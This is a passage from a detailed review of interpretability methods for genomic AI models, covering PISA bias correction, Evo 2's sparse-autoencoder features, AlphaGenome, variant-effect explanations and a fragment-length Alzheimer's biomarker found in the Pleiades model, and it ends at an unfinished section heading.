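An earlier method, *ChromBPNet*, removes a similar bias by first training a small model on tightly packed DNA, where the enzyme leaves its mark but there is little regulatory signal. This was difficult to do for MNase, so McAnany and colleagues obtained the bias from the PISA table:

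1. They trained a model to predict the left and right ends of the fragments separately.
2. A base that positions a nucleosome should affect both of its ends equally, but a base that attracts the enzyme affects only the end beside it. Subtracting one table from the other, after lining up the two ends, therefore cancels the nucleosome signal and leaves the bias.
3. They added up the remaining influences at each position to make an artificial record of the bias, and trained a second model to predict it.
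4. They froze that bias model and trained a third alongside it, so that the two together reproduced the experiment: ln P(bias) + ln P(biology) = ln P(experiment). In practice they also let a simple function adjust the bias term. The third model had only to learn what the bias could not explain.

The diagonal band largely disappeared from the third model. That check used PISA, the same tool that had defined the bias, so it could have missed any bias PISA does not reveal. This resembles, on a small scale, the worry about training AI systems on interpretability results. The corrected model also produced recognisable motifs that biologists already knew to affect nucleosomes, which is more independent evidence that the correction worked. In the uncorrected model, these motifs had been hard to tell apart from the enzyme's preferences.

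According to the scientific paper, the DNA motifs the model mapped were already known, and the new findings are where they occur across the genome and how strongly and how far they act. For instance, motifs for the proteins Abf1 and Reb1 influence nucleosomes over about 750 bases. The model also mapped 12,791 A-rich runs, which ordinary motif searches could not find without many false positives. *A clearer view of what AI learns from DNA* (2026), a Stowers Institute press release, describes the result less precisely, as revealing "previously hidden DNA sequence features".

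Some of these effects reached further on one side than the other, as if something were blocking them. To look for these barriers, the researchers used the model to simulate inserting strong motifs at positions across the yeast genome, and found 4,498 places where the effect switched sides. More than half were within 100 bases of boundaries that a separate experiment, Micro-C, had found by measuring which parts of the DNA touch. This supports the claim that the model learned something about the genome's three-dimensional organisation, even though its training data contained no measurements of contacts. Many of the barriers consist of several runs of A, and nobody yet knows how they work.

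The laboratory experiment tested a different prediction. The team used the model to design small changes to a yeast gene's control region that would move a nucleosome off a binding site. In the main design, two of three mutations created a new Abf1 motif, and the nucleosome moved as intended. One of two further designs also worked, but for the other the model wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome. Two successes out of three are encouraging for design, but the experiment did not test the 4,498 barriers.

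### Accurate models with unreliable explanations

McAnany and colleagues warn that a PISA plot is only as good as the model behind it. *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics*, a *Nature Genetics* review by Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), finds that such models predict held-out regions of the genome well but perform inconsistently on genetic variants and other cell types. The preprint explains how this affects interpretation.

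Attribution scores can be unstable even when a model predicts held-out data well. Training makes a model's outputs more accurate but does not control how steeply they change around each sequence. Suppose an input is 1 if a position holds an A and 0 if it doesn't. The functions x and x² then give the same prediction for every possible sequence, but at x = 1 their gradients are 1 and 2. Gradient-based attribution would therefore give the same base different scores in two models that make identical predictions. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by comparing the prediction with a reference, although BPNet's all-zero reference is not a possible DNA sequence. Nagai and colleagues describe corrections that reduce the noise in gradients.

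Held-out tests can also make a model look better than it is. Related sequences occur on different chromosomes, so the test set may contain close relatives of the training data. A model that does well on such a test may still fail on the altered or artificial sequences that researchers use to interpret it, and the explanation will then be wrong even if the interpretation method works. BPNet's spacing experiment runs this risk because it places motifs in random DNA. Avsec and colleagues partly addressed it by removing motifs from natural sequences instead. The effects were smaller but followed the same pattern.

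A missing motif can likewise reflect a weakness of the model. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* compared two models of immune cells on 1,082 sequences where the finer-grained one predicted better. Attribution found clear motifs in the finer model that were partly or wholly absent from the coarser one. Someone who interpreted only the coarser model might have concluded that those motifs did not matter. Because the sequences were chosen to favour the finer model, the comparison doesn't show how often this happens.

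PISA solves one of the problems in the review, the loss of information when researchers reduce a whole profile to one number, but it cannot correct a model that has learned the wrong rule. To correct such models, Nagai and colleagues recommend running experiments that deliberately change the DNA and feeding the results back into training. Natural genomes contain only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of motifs, so a model trained only on them can make adequate predictions from rough associations.

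### AlphaGenome 2 and prediction alone

Žiga Avsec, who led the BPNet study, is now one of the senior researchers behind AlphaGenome 2, a model Google DeepMind announced in November 2026. It is designed to predict how genetic variants affect different types of human cell (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, *AlphaGenome 2*, 2026). The model takes a million bases of DNA and a chosen tissue or cell type, and predicts gene activity, DNA accessibility, transcription factor binding and other measurements.

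AlphaGenome 2's main results rely on prediction alone. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues report in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* that the model found twice as many of the variants that cause changes in gene activity as earlier models did, at a threshold where 90% of its calls were correct. A user can score a variant without knowing which motifs the model uses, by running the model on the sequence with and without the variant and comparing the outputs.

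The code for the first AlphaGenome includes a way to interpret its predictions, by systematically mutating the bases of a sequence and recording how the predictions change. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), which also uses the first model, scores all 9 billion possible single-base changes in the human genome and provides attributions and more than 2,500 motifs. Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert, who worked on both BPNet and PISA, used the atlas to distinguish transcription factors that only make DNA accessible from those that can also turn genes on and off.

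However, a prediction can sometimes reveal a mechanism by itself. Researchers using the atlas's scores to study unsolved rare diseases found a variant in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant would create a false splice site, where the cell would cut and join its RNA copy of the gene incorrectly, making the protein abnormally long. Laboratory screens confirmed the prediction. Because splicing is one of the model's outputs, the researchers could see what had gone wrong without looking inside the model.

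## The Evo 2 genome model and its features

BPNet and AlphaGenome learn from laboratory measurements, so their outputs have biological names, such as binding or splicing. Evo 2 learns only from DNA sequences, and at each position it outputs a probability for each possible next base. Researchers have used an SAE to search its activations for anything it has learned about genes or viruses.

### The model and its dictionary

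The Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2 in February 2025. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) describes two versions, one with 7 billion weights and one with 40 billion. The larger version trained on 9.3 trillion bases from all the main branches of life and can take in a million bases at once. The training data included phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The team left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as plants and animals) to make it harder to use Evo 2 to design dangerous human viruses.

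Evo 2 can score a mutation without further training. The score is ln P(mutated sequence) − ln P(original sequence), where P is the probability the model gives to a sequence. A very negative score means the mutation makes the DNA look unusual, which is often a sign of harm. The team tested this on ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants and their health effects. For single-base changes in non-coding DNA, the larger model separated harmful from harmless variants with an AUROC of 0.987. PhyloP, a much simpler score that measures how little a position differs between species, reached 0.977.

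Goodfire trained the SAE on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, using its activations at one billion bases, half from eukaryotes and half from prokaryotes (bacteria and similar single-celled organisms). The SAE represents the 4,096 activations after layer 26 of 32 with a dictionary of 32,768 features, an average of 64 of which are active at each base. Goodfire tried several layers and chose layer 26 because its features seemed the most biologically interesting.

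*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in *Nature* in March, describes using other models' predictions to guide Evo 2 as it generated new DNA. Laboratory experiments confirmed that the DNA had the intended pattern of accessible and closed regions. This is good evidence that Evo 2 is useful for design, but the guidance did not come from SAE features.

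### Contrastive feature search

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but even an experienced biologist cannot do this with long strings of A, C, G and T. Mukherjee explains in a blog post how the Evo 2 team got around the problem by starting with a known label and searching for features that match it. To find a feature for prophages, the team went through these steps:

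1. Collect DNA with marked prophages. Brixi and colleagues took stretches of 100,000 bases, each centred on a prophage, from 100 randomly chosen genomes. The marks came from geNomad, a program that combines searches for known viral genes with a neural network.
2. Run the DNA through Evo 2 and the SAE, which gives 32,768 numbers for every base.
3. Average each feature over the bases inside prophages, and again over the bases outside.
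4. Subtract the second average from the first and rank the features by the difference.
5. Test the best candidates on more DNA.

Three invented features show why the subtraction matters.

| Feature | Average inside prophages | Average outside | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

Feature B is the most active feature inside prophages, but it is almost as active everywhere else, perhaps because it responds to bacterial DNA in general. Feature A is therefore the more useful one to examine.

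For some labels the team used a stricter score, Σ fᵢ(4mᵢ − 3), where fᵢ is the feature's activity at base i, and mᵢ is 1 inside the labelled region and 0 outside. Activity inside the region adds to the score, and activity outside subtracts three times as much. A feature that fires with strength 1 on 80 bases inside and 20 outside scores 80 − 60 = 20. If it fired on 30 bases outside instead of 20, it would score 80 − 90 = −10.

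A search that starts from known labels can at first only rediscover known biology. Any new biology has to come from places where the feature and the label disagree. Step 5 is also very important because, among 32,768 features, a few may match a small set of examples by chance.

### The prophage feature

The search for prophages identified feature f/19746. The feature also fires on prophages in *E. coli*, including CPZ-55, the remnant of a virus that can no longer reproduce. The *E. coli* annotations came from a different source, the RefSeq database, so this is a fair check of the feature, though these prophages were already known.

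The feature also fires on the spacers in *E. coli*'s CRISPR array. Bacteria copy spacers from viruses, so the feature might fire there only because Evo 2 has memorised the viral sequences. To test this, Brixi and colleagues altered the array and ran it through the model again.

| Change to the CRISPR array | Activity of f/19746 on the spacers |
|---|---|
| Each spacer scrambled | Same as before |
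| Every repeat replaced by one scrambled sequence | Missing from the first two spacers only |
| Each repeat replaced by a different scrambled sequence | Usual pattern gone |

The feature fires equally well on the scrambled spacers, which came from no virus, so it does not depend on having memorised these particular spacers. The other two changes show that it needs a sequence that recurs at intervals, and that almost any sequence will do once it has appeared a few times.

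Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with phage DNA. This is a reasonable hypothesis, since one feature, f/19746, responds to both, but the test doesn't show that the feature detects viral origin. If it did, its activity on scrambled spacers would be a mistake. The feature may instead respond to two different things, prophages and the layout of a CRISPR array, that happen to share an entry in the dictionary. The test also involved only one array and doesn't show how the feature recognises prophages, which lack this layout. Scrambling the genes inside a prophage would help to answer that.

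All these tests changed the DNA and recorded the feature's response. To learn whether Evo 2 uses the feature, researchers would have to switch it off and check whether the model's predictions inside prophages got worse.

#### Regions that nobody had marked as viral

The most promising result for biology is that f/19746 also fires on DNA that geNomad had not marked as viral. The three unmarked regions where the feature was most active contained genes often found in prophages, such as those for integrases, enzymes that insert DNA into a genome.

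The viral origin of these regions is a hypothesis. Integrases also occur in other mobile elements (stretches of DNA that can move within or between genomes), so their presence does not prove that a virus was involved. It is also unclear what the feature's weaker hits outside marked prophages would look like.

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, used a language model to survey 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics. Most papers reported only one to three cases in which the interpretation matched known biology, 86% used a single interpretability method, and just 2.81% tested their interpretations with laboratory experiments. Zhou, Huang and Li also ran five attribution methods on the same predictions from three DNA models, and the average rank correlation between any two methods was below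 0.4. A researcher who used only one of these methods could easily have found a convincing example without noticing that the others disagreed.

### Frameshifts and the woolly mammoth

Cells read coding DNA in triplets, so losing a single base changes every triplet after it. For example, ATG GCA TTC GAA becomes ATG CAT TCG AA if it loses its fourth base. Biologists call this a frameshift, and it usually ruins the protein.

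To look for a matching feature, Brixi and colleagues introduced mutations into human genes and used a second SAE, trained only on eukaryotic DNA. They listed the 20 features that responded most to each type of mutation. They kept the features that appeared on the lists for both frameshifts and premature stop signals, and discarded any that also ranked highly for milder mutations. Three features remained. One of them, f/24278, fires just after a frameshift or premature stop signal, and the team studied it on new sets of genes.

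This is a rediscovery, since biologists worked out the triplet code in the 1960s. It is still interesting that Evo 2, which was trained without annotations, evidently learned the reading frame from raw sequence. The same is true of features that match binding motifs in human DNA and common shapes in folded proteins.

Other features mark the structure of human genes. In these genes, coding stretches called exons alternate with introns, which the cell cuts out of the RNA copy. One feature fires on coding DNA, another on introns, and two more on the boundaries. The same features also followed the exons and introns of the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in Evo 2's training data.

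The mammoth test covered only one gene, *PDK3*, although the preprint presents it as annotating the mammoth genome. The correct positions of the gene's exons came from the matching gene in the African elephant, whose genome was in Evo 2's training data. The result shows that the features carry over from humans to a distantly related mammal. It is weaker evidence that they would work on a species with no close relative in the training data, and biologists learned nothing new about mammoths from it.

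### The prophage feature on other genomes

Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026), in *LAMBDA*, gave f/19746 a much harder test. LAMBDA is a benchmark for finding phage DNA, and its final task is to scan 80 complete bacterial genomes that contain 386 known prophages. It scores each method with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

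TP and TN are the numbers of correct "phage" and "not phage" calls, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of misses. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0. When the target is rare, the MCC is less easily inflated than AUROC. The detector in the earlier example found 90 of 100 viral stretches but raised 495 false alarms among 9,900 others. Its AUROC could be above 0.9, but its MCC would be only 0.36.

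| Method | Average MCC across the genomes |
|---|---|
| geNomad | 0.794 |
| Classifier on Evo 2's activations | 0.680 |
| Feature f/19746 alone | 0.636 |

In some genomes the feature fired cleanly on prophages. In others it was noisy throughout, or fired occasionally in places unrelated to prophages. A score of 0.636 is still impressive for one feature out of 32,768, especially since the classifier was trained on labelled phage and bacterial DNA. But geNomad, which supplied the labels used to find f/19746, did considerably better than both the feature and the classifier, so someone who only wants to find prophages has no reason to use Evo 2.

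Lindsey and colleagues suggest two explanations for the uneven results. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or its information about prophages may be spread over several features, including f/19746. The classifier can use all the activations at once, and its higher score fits the second explanation.

As a control, the benchmark also includes an untrained copy of Evo 2 with random weights. A linear probe for telling phage from bacterial DNA in separate fragments of 8,000 bases scored 0.974 with Evo 2's activations and 0.704 with the untrained copy's. Training clearly improved the score a lot, but a probe can do quite well on an easy test even when the model has learned nothing.

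#### How often an unmarked region is a virus

LAMBDA also gives some idea of how often regions flagged only by a model are phages. The team found 305 regions that at least two of 17 classifiers, built on various DNA models, labeled as phage but the reference annotations did not. After examining the genes in every region, the researchers judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 showed only weak signs of a phage or looked like something else, often another kind of mobile element.

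The best candidates are convincing. One region of about 44,000 bases in the bacterium *Gordonia iterans* has eight genes for the head of a virus and its packaging, and ten for the tail. These genes are strong evidence that the region is viral, and the classifiers did not use them directly. However, the region was found by classifiers trained to detect phages, not by an SAE feature. The lesson for f/19746 is that a region containing an integrase is more likely to be a false alarm than the three displayed examples suggest. Reviewing all the feature's unmarked hits in the same way would show how many are real.

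### Do SAE features match biology better than raw activations?

Another benchmark, the 2026 conference paper *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders*, tested Evo 2 on many human annotations. SAE features were more interpretable than the model's raw activations in 42 of 55 evaluations, and in 26 of those 42 they had an F1 score above 0.7. Features from intermediate layers did especially well. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA helped it recover human features.

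This need not conflict with LAMBDA, where a classifier on raw activations beat an SAE feature. The LAMBDA classifier could combine thousands of activations to detect one thing, whereas interpretability depends on how closely a pattern matches a concept that people recognise. An SAE can therefore make a model easier to interpret without making it better at detection. All 55 evaluations used existing annotations, so the successes are rediscoveries. They make it more plausible that unlabelled features also mean something, but they do not show what those features mean.

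A study of a different DNA model, Nucleotide Transformer, came closer to a confirmed discovery. *Decode-gLM* reports that SAE features in that model responded to a control sequence from cytomegalovirus, a virus that infects humans, even though the training data were supposed to contain no viral genomes. The researchers traced the signal to contamination in reference databases, which they could check independently of the model by looking at the database entries. The discovery is about errors in the data rather than biology, but such errors can mislead anyone who uses the databases.

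### The tree of life

SAEs are used to find separate features, but a model may encode some knowledge as distances between activations. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* tested whether the model's activations for closely related bacteria are also close together.

The researchers sampled random stretches of DNA from more than 2,400 species, covering about 5% of each genome, and averaged the activations at layer 24 to get one list of numbers per species. They chose the stretches independently for each species, so two species could not look alike merely because the same gene was compared in both. They took the true evolutionary distances from a published family tree based on 120 genes.

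They then trained a linear map that reduces each species' list x to ten numbers, z = W(x − b). The predicted distance between two species is the angle between their z lists, multiplied by a constant. These predictions correlated at 0.98 with the true distances. When the team held out whole branches of the tree during training, the correlation on those branches was about 0.9.

The result is a rediscovery, because the researchers trained the map on a tree that biologists had already built. It also has a fairly simple explanation, which is that related bacteria tend to use short combinations of bases at similar rates. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four bases were enough to predict positions in the ten-number space, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2 may therefore be recognising these frequencies rather than reconstructing a species' ancestry, since recognising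 them would help it predict the next base. An untrained network might also pass on some of this information, so it would be a useful control.

The new finding is about the model. Goodfire argues that the species lie on a curved surface in Evo 2's activation space, and that SAEs do not describe such surfaces well. If so, a list of separate features will miss part of what Evo 2 has learned.

### Explaining genetic variants

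The most practical of these projects concerns patients. When doctors sequence the DNA of a child with a rare disease, they often find variants that ClinVar lists as being of uncertain significance. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a system, built in collaboration with Mayo Clinic, that predicts whether a variant causes disease and suggests how. It works in three stages:

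1. A probe compares Evo 2's activations on the normal and the altered sequence, and predicts whether the variant is harmful.
2. Other probes, trained on known annotations such as splice sites and parts of proteins, estimate what the variant disrupts. If the splice-site probe responds strongly to the normal sequence and weakly to the altered one, the variant has probably damaged a splice site.
3. A language model turns these results, together with background information about the gene, into a written explanation.

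The first probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-base variants in ClinVar. It also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, although it had not trained on any. However, Brixi and colleagues point out that ClinVar favours well-studied variants whose significance is often already established. The uncertain variants that doctors most need help with may be harder to classify.

The evidence for the explanations is weaker. Another language model graded them on 154 well-documented variants and gave an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from basic information about the variant, without the probes. This suggests that the probes improved the explanations, but the result relies on a language model's grades and covers only mechanisms that were already known.

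The explanations may also not reflect how the prediction was made. The probe that predicts harm is separate from the probes that detect disruption, so a variant can change the splice-site probe's output even if splicing had nothing to do with the prediction of harm. A doctor may care more about whether the explanation is biologically correct, which only an experiment can establish.

Goodfire has published predictions for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, including about 2 million of uncertain significance. It describes the explanations as hypotheses that need laboratory tests, and notes that the probes can detect only known mechanisms. The explanations that match well-understood variants are rediscoveries. None of the others is a confirmed discovery yet, unlike AlphaGenome's prediction for *DNM1*, which laboratory screens have supported.

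### A search that opened no model

Brixi and colleagues hoped that interpretability would help biologists "mine for unexplored biological systems". In September 2026, Anthropic reported a find of this sort made without interpretability. According to *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), about 950 AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude model searched a massive DNA database and found what the company called a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. The agents searched the DNA records directly, so nobody had to examine the activations of Claude or of any DNA model.

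Anthropic's experts do not know what the system does, so the discovery remains a hypothesis about function. The same is true of the unmarked regions where f/19746 activates, although they attracted far less attention.

Its originality is also in dispute. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a scientist at the University of Copenhagen doubted the AI had made the discovery independently. He said that his team had shared research with Claude and that Anthropic's result matched it. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that the claim was still causing controversy in October.

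The dispute matters more for who deserves credit and how much the agents did alone than for whether the system exists. If the Copenhagen team found the same pattern independently, that is a reason to take the pattern more seriously, but its function is still unknown.

The agents' search shows that researchers can get from a large DNA database to a candidate worth testing without examining a model's internals. The advantage of an SAE feature is that researchers can apply the same test to every base in a genome and count its errors, as Lindsey and colleagues did. To compare the two methods properly, someone would have to run both on the same database and test the candidates from each in the laboratory.

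## An Alzheimer's blood test and the signal its model used

In January 2026 Goodfire applied probes and SAEs to Pleiades, a medical model that can identify people with Alzheimer's disease from DNA in their blood. Its developer, Prima Mente, did not know why it worked well. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which Goodfire wrote with Prima Mente, reports that Pleiades relied mostly on the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected it to rely on something else.

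### Pleiades and DNA in the blood

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where enzymes cut it into short fragments known as cell-free DNA. A blood sample contains millions of these fragments from many tissues. Some of the cytosines (the base C) in the fragments carry a chemical attachment called a methyl group. This methylation helps control which genes a cell uses, so its pattern can show what type of cell a fragment came from, such as a nerve cell or a white blood cell.

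Prima Mente trained the model Pleiades on human DNA with the methylation marked. The 2025 preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduced the model in three sizes, the largest with 7 billion weights. The training set had 1.9 trillion tokens, each either a base or a sign that a methyl group is present.

Pleiades reads one fragment at a time, but a diagnosis has to draw on all of a patient's fragments. Prima Mente's system combines them in four steps:

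1. Keep only the fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's.
2. Run each fragment through Pleiades to get a list of activations.
3. Use a second network to combine the lists from each region into one, and then the regions into a single list for the patient.
4. Predict from that list whether the patient has Alzheimer's.

The team trained this classifier on more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the patients and controls were well matched for age and sex. Decoding Bio's *BioByte 146*, a newsletter on AI in biology, gives the original preprint's AUROC as 0.82. The trade magazine GEN reports an 89% "success rate" for Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease together, but doesn't explain how Prima Mente calculated it.

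### The nine features

Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades, which feeds the disease classifier. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were worse at predicting where in the genome it came from. Length is easy for a model to encode because it is the number of bases the model has processed. An untrained copy of Pleiades might encode it too, so the probe result alone provides little information about the disease.

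To find out what the classifier used, Goodfire trained an SAE on the same layer and applied gradient attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to dominate because earlier studies of Alzheimer's had concentrated on it.

Tests on other models showed that gradient attribution can mislead, so switching the nine features off would be a more direct check. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, a shorter account for prospective customers, mentions that the team ablated the main signals to look for weaker ones, but gives no results.

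Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than fragments with a lot. A feature that correlates with fragment length will therefore tend to correlate with methylation too, which makes the two signals harder to separate.

### Why 167 base pairs is a natural length

Fragment lengths follow a pattern because most of the DNA in a cell is wound around nucleosomes, the protein spools that PISA helped researchers study in yeast. Researchers measure the lengths in base pairs, since each base on one strand of DNA pairs with a base on the other. About 147 base pairs wrap around the core of the spool. Another protein, histone H1, holds roughly 20 more where the DNA enters and leaves, as *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic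 alterations* explains. Enzymes cut most easily in the exposed DNA between spools, so the most common fragment in blood is about 147 + 20 = 167 base pairs long. A much shorter fragment suggests that an enzyme cut into DNA that the spool usually protects.

Goodfire looked for these lengths in Pleiades. The team reduced the activations for each fragment to three dimensions and found that fragments of increasing length lay along a smooth U-shaped curve. They then measured how sharply the curve bent at each point. Several lengths stood out, including 147 and 167, and Goodfire suggests that the model represents them in more detail.

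This is a rather uncertain rediscovery. In the account, 167 base pairs is a point of minimum curvature in one place and a peak in another. Fragments of about that length are also the most common, so the model may treat them differently just because it was trained on so many examples.

### Replacing Pleiades with a simple model

If length really carries most of the signal, a much simpler model should be able to use it. Goodfire built one in these steps:

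1. Take 354 regions of the genome, chosen for their relevance to four types of neural and immune cell.
2. Calculate seven measures of fragment length in each region, such as the average and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a whole nucleosome core. This gives 354 × 7 = 2,478 candidate features.
3. For each person, replace every value with its rank among that person's regions.
4. Draw 100 random samples from the training group, with some people repeated and others left out, and select useful features in each. Keep the features selected in at least 90 samples. Eleven survived.
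5. Fit a logistic regression, which adds up the 11 values with a weight for each and turns the total z into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Ranking is meant to remove differences between batches of samples. Suppose one person's average fragment lengths in three regions are 160, 166 and 172 base pairs, and another laboratory's method makes every fragment 5 base pairs longer. The values become 165, 171 and 177, but the ranks are still 1, 2 and 3. After ranking, the regression can detect only that certain regions have unusually short or long fragments compared with the same person's other regions, not whether patients have shorter fragments overall.

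The repeated sampling removes features that depend on a few unusual people. It protects less against coincidences across the whole group, because every sample comes from the same 81 people. The team therefore tested the regression on 25 people from a separate cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. The team also built regressions in the same way from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

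| Signal used | Tested on | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | OPTIMA | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | OPTIMA | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | OPTIMA | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | OPTIMA | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | OPTIMA | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | OPTIMA | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| Final classifier | Parkinson's dataset | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

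The length regression scores close to the 0.82 that Decoding Bio gives for Pleiades, and it uses 11 inputs that anyone can inspect. If the result holds up, it would be useful in practice, because a laboratory could measure fragment lengths without running a 7-billion-weight model. But similar scores do not prove that the regression works the same way as Pleiades.

### What 25 people can show

The 95% interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result. For length alone, it runs from 0.56, which would be nearly useless, to 0.95, which would be excellent. The interval excludes 0.5, so there is some evidence that length predicts Alzheimer's in this cohort, but it is too wide to show much about how well.

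The intervals are so wide because, with only 25 people, each person has a large effect on the AUROC. If 12 of the 25 had Alzheimer's, the AUROC would depend on 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a control. Each patient appears in 13 pairs, so moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 13/156, or about 0.08. That is more than the 0.06 gained by adding methylation and cell type to length, so the gain may well be due to chance.

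Goodfire concludes that length generalises better than the signals other researchers had proposed. Length scored well above methylation, 0.78 against 0.55, but Goodfire reports no test of the difference. The two scores' intervals overlap, which doesn't rule out a reliable difference. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the interval for the difference of 0.23 runs very roughly from −0.1 to 0.55, which includes zero. Both regressions were tested on the same people, so their errors may partly cancel and the true interval may be narrower. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that length generalises better.

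Methylation may also have performed poorly for reasons specific to this study. A 2025 review, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, describes work that used methylation patterns specific to nerve cells to identify every participant with Alzheimer's.

### Disease, sample handling or confounding

Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because it reflects the disease, or because of some artefact of data collection or another difference between patients and controls.

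The disease could plausibly change fragment lengths if affected cells package their DNA differently and leave more of it exposed to enzymes. The features for very short fragments, which appeared unusually often among the 11, fit this idea, as does a study of ALS, a disease that kills the nerve cells controlling movement. *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Heuer, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) found shorter fragments on average in patients than in healthy people in two cohorts of 96 samples each, after adjusting for age, sex and ethnicity. The ALS study supports the idea only indirectly, because it compared average fragment length across the genome, a measure that Goodfire's ranking discards.

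Goodfire also found that some informative regions lie near genes linked to Alzheimer's. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers had chosen the regions for their relevance to the disease.

#### How laboratories handle the blood

Storage and processing can change fragment lengths too. In 219 clinical samples, *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* found shorter fragments in plasma processed immediately than in archived plasma, probably because blood cells in the archived samples had burst and released their DNA. Different extraction kits also gave different lengths. If a clinic processed its patients' blood immediately but used archived samples for the controls, a classifier could learn to tell the two groups apart by how their samples were handled.

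Ranking would remove an effect that was the same in every region, but it might not remove the effect of DNA from burst blood cells, which could alter some regions more than others. The OPTIMA result is better evidence against a handling artifact. A handling difference peculiar to the Oxford study should not help the model classify samples collected separately, unless patients and controls in OPTIMA had also been handled differently in a similar way.

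#### Other illnesses and age

Confounding is harder to rule out. Curtis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients*, examined blood from 882 people and found that patients with blood clots or autoimmune diseases such as lupus had fragment patterns very similar to those of people with advanced cancer. The patterns correlated with markers of inflammation, and conventional cancer tests based on them produced many false positives. If the Alzheimer's patients had more inflammation or vascular disease than the controls, Goodfire's regression could be detecting that difference.

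The Parkinson's result counts somewhat against this explanation. If the classifier had detected a general sign of inflammation or dying nerve cells, it might have scored above chance on Parkinson's patients. It scored 0.51, which Goodfire takes to mean that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned a quirk of the Alzheimer's samples would also score about 0.5 on a different dataset. A better test would measure inflammation in every participant and check whether fragment length still separated patients from controls with similar levels.

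Age needs the same treatment. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, using sequencing data from 1,446 people, reports that fragment sizes change with age. Matching for age largely controls for this in the training group, but the OPTIMA participants differed in age.

### Whether anyone needed the model

Researchers noticed unusual fragment lengths in cancer patients more than 25 years ago, as Curtis and colleagues recount, and have often used them in cancer tests since. Others had already applied the idea to other diseases without a large model. *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients* (Cui, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared 48 stroke patients with 20 healthy people, and Heuer and colleagues took their approach to ALS directly from cancer research.

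Goodfire writes that nobody had systematically applied fragment patterns to Alzheimer's, but the 2025 review of Alzheimer's genetics mentions an earlier comparison that found notable differences in fragmentation between patients and healthy controls. The record on ageing also reports detecting Alzheimer's from fragment patterns, in a group of 645 people. This supports a link between fragmentation and the disease in a much larger group than Goodfire's, and shows that ordinary sequencing and analysis could lead to the same signal. The record is undated, so it is unclear who was first.

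A researcher could therefore have tried fragment length without Pleiades. Goodfire's more modest claim is that interpretability helps with "hypothesis triage", which means deciding which ideas to test first. Prima Mente had thousands of possible signals and limited laboratory time, and Pleiades pointed to one that the team had ranked low.

Triage is most useful when each signal takes a lot of work to test, such as months in a laboratory. Here the first test was easy. Goodfire ran the same regression on length, methylation and cell type, and anyone who had done that at the start would have seen length perform best. Looking inside the model still had a statistical advantage, because it gave Goodfire a reason to favour length before testing it on OPTIMA. Someone who tries dozens of signals on 25 people and reports the best will often be reporting a chance result.

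### Validation since January

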